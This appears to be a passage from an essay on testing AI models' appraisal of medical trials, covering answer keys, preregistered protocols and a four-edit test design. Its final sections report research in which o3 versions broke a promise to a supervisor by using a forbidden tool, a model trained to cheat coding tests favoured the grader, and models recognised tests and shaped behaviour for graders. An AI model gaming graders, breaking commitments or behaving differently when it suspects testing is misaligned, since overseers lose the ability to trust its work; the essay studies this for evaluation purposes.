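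The preregistered study shows that a model's rating can exceed the signal a probe finds, but it has considerable limits. A probe detects only one kind of pattern, so the model may still contain information about a motive when the reading is near zero. The size of the gap also depends on where the researchers place zero, though ratings for duty and concern for others still exceeded the signal with the other zero points they tried. The researchers wrote the training texts with help from language models and could look inside only one fairly small model. Four Claude models gave broadly similar ratings, but those ratings may not have had the same internal cause.

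The experiment also didn't test explanations, because the model only produced ratings. A rating that exceeds an internal signal isn't evidence that the model intended to deceive. Someone could adapt the method to medical evidence by training a probe on descriptions of sound and flawed trials, then comparing its readings with the model's stated risk-of-bias ratings. That might show whether the model had detected a flaw it didn't report. To find out whether the flaw affected the verdict, the tester would still have to change the flaw and see whether the verdict changed.

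### Human reviewers rationalise too

People also favour evidence for what they already believe and may give reasons they didn't use. *CogBias* (2026) traces research on this preference to a 1960 experiment by Wason, in which people tried to discover a rule behind sequences of three numbers and mostly proposed sequences that fitted their guess. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave the task to 11 models and found the same tendency. It therefore seems unfair to demand that a model give a complete and accurate account of its reasons when no human reviewer could.

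Before reviewers see the results, they state in a protocol which studies they will include, which outcomes matter and how they will judge bias. Readers then don't have to trust the reviewers' self-knowledge, because the protocol makes it harder for them to find fault only with the studies that disagree with them. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) makes the general point that people who want a positive result and can choose their analysis after seeing the results will reliably find one. Protocols don't eliminate the problem, because reviewers often know the famous trials beforehand and still have to use judgement when they apply the rules.

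A tester could ask the same of a model. For the pain trials, the model would first see only each trial's methods and funding. It would rate the flaws and state how they should affect the verdict, perhaps by giving priority to blinded trials if they disagree with unblinded ones. The tester would save these commitments before revealing the results. Because the model would rate the flaws without knowing the results, it couldn't reserve its criticism for the trials that opposed its preferred answer.

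Some AI evaluators already commit themselves in this way. Researchers fixed their predictions, prompts and pass marks before collecting data for *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), and kept the original file even if they later found a mistake in it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, applied a similar rule to the model. Before comparing two summaries, it wrote notes on each, citing passages from the source. It could not edit the notes afterwards, and it had to score and rank the summaries from them. Tapwal and colleagues report that this made the model's judgements much less sensitive to misleading labels. However, the model could see the labels while it wrote its notes, so they could have biased the notes. Hiding the results until the notes are finished would be a stronger safeguard.

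It could still fail with well-known trials. Windisch's models could usually tell from a title alone whether a trial had succeeded, so a model might recognise a trial from its methods and remember the result. Fixed notes can also lose information. On MedEvidence, DeepSeek V3 became less accurate when it had to grade the studies and answer from its own summaries. And a model that is biased toward a particular verdict, whether for an undisclosed reason or because of its training, can bend a vague rule as a person can. The tester should therefore change the funder even after the model has committed to a protocol. If the protocol gives funding no role and the verdict still changes more than it would by chance across repeated runs, the stated rules did not decide the verdict.

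## What should count as the right answer, and what would a better test look like?

Even if a model commits to a protocol, a tester needs to know which verdict is correct. MedEvidence and SciConBench both use the conclusions of Cochrane reviews as the answer key. A model that disagrees with the reviewers therefore loses marks even when it is right.

Intravenous magnesium after a heart attack is a case where someone who doubted the pooled result would have been right. Ten randomised trials with 3,685 patients gave a pooled odds ratio for death of about 0.65, so magnesium seemed to cut the odds of dying by about a third. Then ISIS-4, a trial of roughly 50,000 people, found no effect. A test based on the first ten trials would have rewarded models for saying that magnesium works and penalised any model that doubted it.

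In *The interpretation of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, Shrier, Boivin and colleagues (2008) gave this evidence to eight researchers who had all published systematic reviews or meta-analyses. The researchers received the trials in chronological order, in six packages with ready-made meta-analyses, and had to ignore anything else they knew. The table shows three of the packages.

| Trials so far | Fixed-effect odds ratio | Random-effects odds ratio | Agreed that magnesium had been shown to help | Would recommend it |
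|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| 20, including ISIS-4 | 1.02 | 0.65 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 23 | 1.01 | 0.75 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

After ten trials, one sceptical reviewer thought the effect was unreasonably large and suspected publication bias. An answer key based on the majority view would have marked this reviewer wrong, but ISIS-4 later supported the reviewer's view. After ISIS-4, the fixed-effect and random-effects results pointed to different conclusions, as they do for the pain trials, and the reviewers split evenly on whether to recommend magnesium.

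Shrier and colleagues chose magnesium because they knew that the meta-analyses and the huge trial conflicted, so most questions should produce less disagreement. The reviewers may also have had different standards for what counts as "shown", or different views about the risk of side effects. Still, they had relevant experience and the same data, and several of them would have agreed with a model whichever answer it gave.

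### How often experts disagree

Many questions have more than one review. *A Case Study of Discordant Overlapping Meta-Analyses* cites a random sample of meta-analyses from 2010, in which 67% overlapped with at least one other. It also reports that there were 21 meta-analyses on vitamin D and fractures by 2012, although the 21st identified only 14 relevant trials.

*Systematic Differences between Cochrane and Non-Cochrane Meta-Analyses on the Same Topic* (Useem, Brennan and colleagues, 2015) compared 40 pairs of cardiovascular meta-analyses. Each pair, one from Cochrane and one not, covered the same treatment and outcome and was published within five years of each other. The results disagreed in 15 pairs (37.5%). Seven pairs differed in statistical significance, five in the direction of the effect, and three in its size by at least a factor of two. Some of these differences may be trivial,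 since risk ratios of 0.98 and 1.02 would count as opposite directions.

The reviewers had often pooled different trials. Only 129 of the 344 trials in the pairs appeared in both reviews. This matters more for SciConBench than for MedEvidence, because an AI that finds its own studies could defensibly choose different ones and reach a different conclusion.

Experts can disagree even about a single dataset. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026), 457 analysts reanalysed the data behind 100 published studies. Each study had at least five analysts, who received one of its claims and the original data and chose their own methods. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. For 34 studies, all the analysts assigned to the study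 supported the original claim.

Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise more highly were no more likely to match the original result. The analysts knew the published claim, which may have drawn some towards it and led others to look for a different answer. The project didn't combine studies, and social science data often leave analysts more choices than a drug trial does. Claims from experiments held up better than claims from observational data.

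For 80 of the 100 claims, however, more than half of the analysts agreed with the original conclusion. So a tester could get a more dependable answer key by asking several expert teams the same question and recording how they split. If five of eight teams choose "lower" and three choose "uncertain", a model that says "uncertain" should get some credit. Using several teams for each question would be expensive.

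### How quickly reviews go out of date

*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date* (2007), by Shojania and colleagues, followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005. For half of them, new evidence that substantively changed what was known about a treatment's benefits or harms appeared within 5.5 years. For 23% it appeared within two years, and for 7% it was already available when the review came out.

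Reviewers' conclusions change much less often. *Investing in updating* (French, McDonald and colleagues, 2005) compared the Cochrane reviews of 1998 with their 2002 versions. Reviewers had updated 254 of them and changed the conclusions of 23, or 9%. All 23 were among the 137 reviews that had gained new studies, so the rate for those was about 17%. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* (Bashir, Surian and Dunn, 2018) found changed conclusions in eight of 204 updated Cochrane reviews, or 4%. Among the 77 that had gained trials, the rate was at most about 10%.

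A conclusion can also stay the same because nobody has revisited it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, found that 64.3% of 8,477 Cochrane reviews had never been updated. Many of these may still be correct, since some topics attract no new trials, but a tester can't assume they are.

In a test like MedEvidence, an old review causes problems mainly when the model remembers later research. A model that recalls a later, larger trial may give the answer that is correct today and be marked wrong. If it uses only the supplied studies, it should reach the conclusion they support, whatever later trials found.

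Cochrane reviews are still a reasonable answer key despite these problems. The reviewers state their conclusions explicitly, appraise each study and record why they are uncertain, so a tester can investigate any disagreement. If one answer in ten in the key were wrong, a perfect model would still score about 90%, far above DeepSeek V3's 62.4% on MedEvidence. The errors would matter more when comparing two models that scored 88% and 91%, because mistakes in the key could easily explain the gap. As models improve, agreement with reviewers will become a less useful measure.

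### Judging the process instead

If experts can't agree on the answers, a tester could judge the model's process instead. Lizheng Shi, a professor at Tulane University, argues in AJMC's *Who Gets to Decide the Gold Standard in AI-Systematic Literature Reviews* (2026) that a transparent, well-documented process can be an acceptable gold standard. Shi points out that people already tolerate some error in reviews done entirely by humans. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites research suggesting that about 15% of the data items human reviewers extract contain mistakes, though most are minor.

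More than 30 authors from evidence synthesis organisations developed the main guidance on this process, RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). Four of those organisations, including Cochrane, adopted its aims in a joint statement, *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). The statement makes human reviewers responsible for the finished review and requires human oversight of any AI. Reviewers must report every use in which an AI makes or suggests a judgement, such as rating a trial's risk of bias. They should name the tool, its version and the date, explain why it suits their review, and publish the prompts and outputs where practical.

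These rules would make it much easier to find out what went wrong in a review, but they wouldn't establish that a model's stated reasons are its real ones. If a sponsor's name influenced the model's conclusion and the model didn't say so, a reviewer could publish every prompt and output and the record would still look complete.

RAISE also asks for evidence that a tool performs well, so evaluators still need correct answers. In *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, a set of slides for a National Academies committee, Thomas and Hair note that reference answers for data extraction and risk of bias take a long time to produce, and that models may have seen them in training. They want evaluators to develop and test prompts on separate data, and to check whether a model's responses are stable. They also report that the field has no consensus on how accurate a tool should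 be. On one slide they warn that "Summarisation is not synthesis", so a tool that has passed a test of summaries still needs a test of conclusions.

### Other answer keys

A tester who wants answers that don't depend on reviewers' judgement has several options.

| Source of the answer | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A later, decisive trial | It measures the effect directly | Few questions have one, and models may remember the famous ones |
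| A large preregistered replication | Researchers report it however it turns out | There are few of them, and each tests one version of an experiment |
| An experiment whose result the model hasn't seen | There can be thousands of questions | The evidence may need little appraisal |
| An invented set of studies | The tester knows the true effect, and no model has seen it | The tester decides how much each flaw distorts the results |

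A tester could use a later trial as the answer key by showing the model only the earlier evidence and asking how likely the later trial is to find a benefit. A single result can't show whether the forecast was reasonable. Someone who read the ten magnesium trials and gave a 70% chance of success may have judged them well and been unlucky. The tester would need many such questions to check the model's calibration. Using trials that have started but not yet reported would prevent leakage, though the tester might have to wait years for the answers. The later trial may also have enrolled different patients. Some of Shrier's reviewers, for example, recommended magnesium only for patients who weren't receiving clot-dissolving drugs.

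A test that used large replications as the right answer would be more vulnerable to a shortcut. In the 15 psychology comparisons described earlier, the meta-analyses' effects were on average almost three times as large as the replicated ones, so a model could score well by dividing every pooled effect by three without reading any of the studies.

Held-out experiments like those in EDB-Bio can provide thousands of questions, but they don't test whether a model detects that a trial was badly run.

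With invented studies, a tester can include any flaw, but the exact answer may be impossible to work out. Suppose the true effect of a painkiller is 0.05, and the tester decides that a lack of blinding adds 0.45. Every unblinded trial then reports about 0.50. A model can reason that these results are probably too high, but it can't tell from the reports by how much. It would be unfair to mark the model down for failing to answer 0.05, but the tester could reasonably expect it to trust the same result more if the trials had been blinded.

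A tester can therefore avoid some of the difficulty by grading how the model's answer changes. Experts may disagree about whether the evidence on magnesium was convincing, but they should agree that a second copy of the same trial report adds nothing to it.

### A test with four edits

The five pain trials can illustrate such a test. The trials and all the numbers below are invented. In the original version, the model reads full reports of four small trials that each found an effect of 0.50 and a large one that found 0.02. The reports name a well-known treatment and describe sound methods for all five trials. Using only these reports, the model has to give the probability that the treatment relieves pain by at least 0.2 standard deviations on average, and explain its answer.

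The tester then makes one edit at a time and runs each version in a new session.

- *Duplicate a report.* The tester adds a second report of one small trial, in different words but with the same registration number, dates and patients.
- *Change the standard error.* One small trial's standard error falls from 0.20 to 0.04. Its sample grows from about 100 people to about 2,500, and its confidence interval and p-value change to match.
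- *Reveal a flaw.* The report of one small trial now says that allocation was not concealed, so the staff enrolling patients could see which treatment the next patient would get.
- *Change the name.* An invented name replaces the treatment's name in every report.

The table shows how the probability of a worthwhile benefit should change under four ways of reaching a verdict. A fixed-effect meta-analysis produced the pooled effects, including 0.09 for the original trials.

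| Edit | Memory | Vote counting | Pooling without appraisal | Weighing quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate a small trial's report | No change | Rises, as the vote goes from 4–1 to 5–1 | Rises slightly, as the pooled effect goes from 0.09 to 0.10 | No change |
| Cut its standard error to 0.04 | No change | No change, as the trial was already significant | Rises sharply, as the pooled effect goes from 0.09 to 0.27 | Rises |
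| Reveal that its allocation was not concealed | No change | No change | No change | Falls slightly |
| Give the treatment an unfamiliar name | Changes, in a direction that depends on the treatment's reputation | No change | No change | No change |

Each column has a different pattern, so the four edits together can distinguish strategies that a single verdict can't. A model that relies on memory should respond only to the name, and one that counts votes should respond only to the duplicate. Careful appraisal is the only strategy in the table that responds to the lack of concealment.

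The effect of the standard error edit depends on how the model pools the trials. A random-effects meta-analysis gives 0.37 before the edit and 0.38 after it. A model that pooled this way would hardly change its estimate, so a tester could mistake it for one that ignored precision. The tester should calculate both predictions beforehand and ask the model which method it used.

The concealment edit should have only a small effect, because the other three small trials are still sound. If a reviewer left out the flawed trial entirely, the fixed-effect estimate would fall from 0.09 to 0.07, and its interval would go from barely excluding zero to barely including it. Chance differences between runs could easily hide a change this small. Suppose a model's stated probability typically varies by five percentage points between identical runs, and the edit should lower it by five. The tester would need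 about 16 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tester could instead put the flaw in all four small trials, which should lower the probability much more.

The tester should also run a version with the flaw in the large trial instead. The main evidence against the treatment would then be weaker, so the model's estimate of the probability of a benefit should rise. A model that becomes more pessimistic whenever it reads about a flaw would lower its estimate in both versions. Without this check, the tester could mistake general pessimism for careful appraisal, a problem that also affected the prompts for reducing spin.

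A model can have good reason to change its verdict when the treatment's name changes. A doctor who knows how a drug works has some relevant evidence that five trial reports don't contain, which is why the instructions restrict the model to the reports. An odd name might also make a model suspicious, so the tester could try several invented names, as well as the names of real treatments with good and bad reputations. If the verdict changes with the treatment's reputation while the trials stay the same, the model is relying on what it already knew.

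Real models will probably show a mix of these patterns. A model might recognise the duplicate, respond correctly to the standard error and still be influenced by a famous name. How much each factor changed its answer would then be more informative than a pass or fail, and the tester would need many sets of trials to find out whether those effects were typical.

### What a pass would show

If a model responds correctly to all four edits across many topics, its verdicts depend on the right features of the evidence. That is good evidence of competence but weaker evidence of honesty.

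The tester can also check whether the explanations disclose what changed the verdict, as in the faithfulness tests described earlier. But a model could pass this check too and still have a reason it doesn't state. It might weigh the trials carefully only because it expects a grader to reward careful weighing. As long as the grader wanted the right answer, the model would give the same answers as one trying to get the medicine right. Its answers could differ if it believed that graders preferred confident conclusions.

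### Models that answer for the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect this. It defines *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where a grader is any process that scores the model, such as an automatic marker in training. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured this dependence in three steps.

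1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which graders reward one thing and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
2. They further trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

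Graders and users have to want opposite things. If the documents said only that graders like a certain style of code, a model might adopt that style because it assumed users liked it too.

Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its work. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. With the preferences swapped, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version was also much more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences in a second task, where it had an incentive to falsify a report.

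The method passed a reasonable check. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, and the measurement mostly identified which was which. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still slightly favoured graders on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested a version that Redwood Research's training had taught to cheat on coding tests. On one coding-style choice, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

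These results don't establish how often released models seek reward. The o3 versions came from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. A low score would also be hard to interpret, because models sometimes failed to recall the implanted beliefs during a task.

Still, a tester could adapt the method to medical evidence. The tester would train one copy of a model to expect that graders reward definite verdicts while doctors want to hear about uncertainty, and a second copy to expect the reverse. Both copies would then read the two HIV trials. If the first answered "higher" and the second answered "uncertain", the model's beliefs about its grader would have determined its medical conclusion. The tester could also run the four edits on both copies to see whether the model still appraises evidence carefully when it believes graders don't value that. This requires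 permission to train the model further, so outside testers could do it only with open models or a developer's help.

### Models that recognise a test

Højmark and colleagues implanted beliefs through training partly because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one of their examples, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. In another, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test and wrote its code in the style the user wanted. In such cases, the test may understate a model's interest in its grader.

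As described, the four-edit test would be easy for a model to recognise as a test. Four real trials wouldn't all find an effect of exactly 0.50, and a search for the invented treatment would find nothing. A tester could vary the results slightly, write the reports in different styles, and mix the test prompts with ordinary requests to summarise studies. The tester could also add an obvious sign of testing to some versions and check whether the model appraises the trials more carefully when the sign is present.

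Reading the model's reasoning for mentions of a test would help, but a model could recognize a test without mentioning it. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

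A model that recognises the four-edit test still has to work out how each edit should affect the verdict to pass. Recognition therefore weakens the test less as a measure of competence than as a measure of honesty, because the model may be less careful when it thinks nobody is checking.
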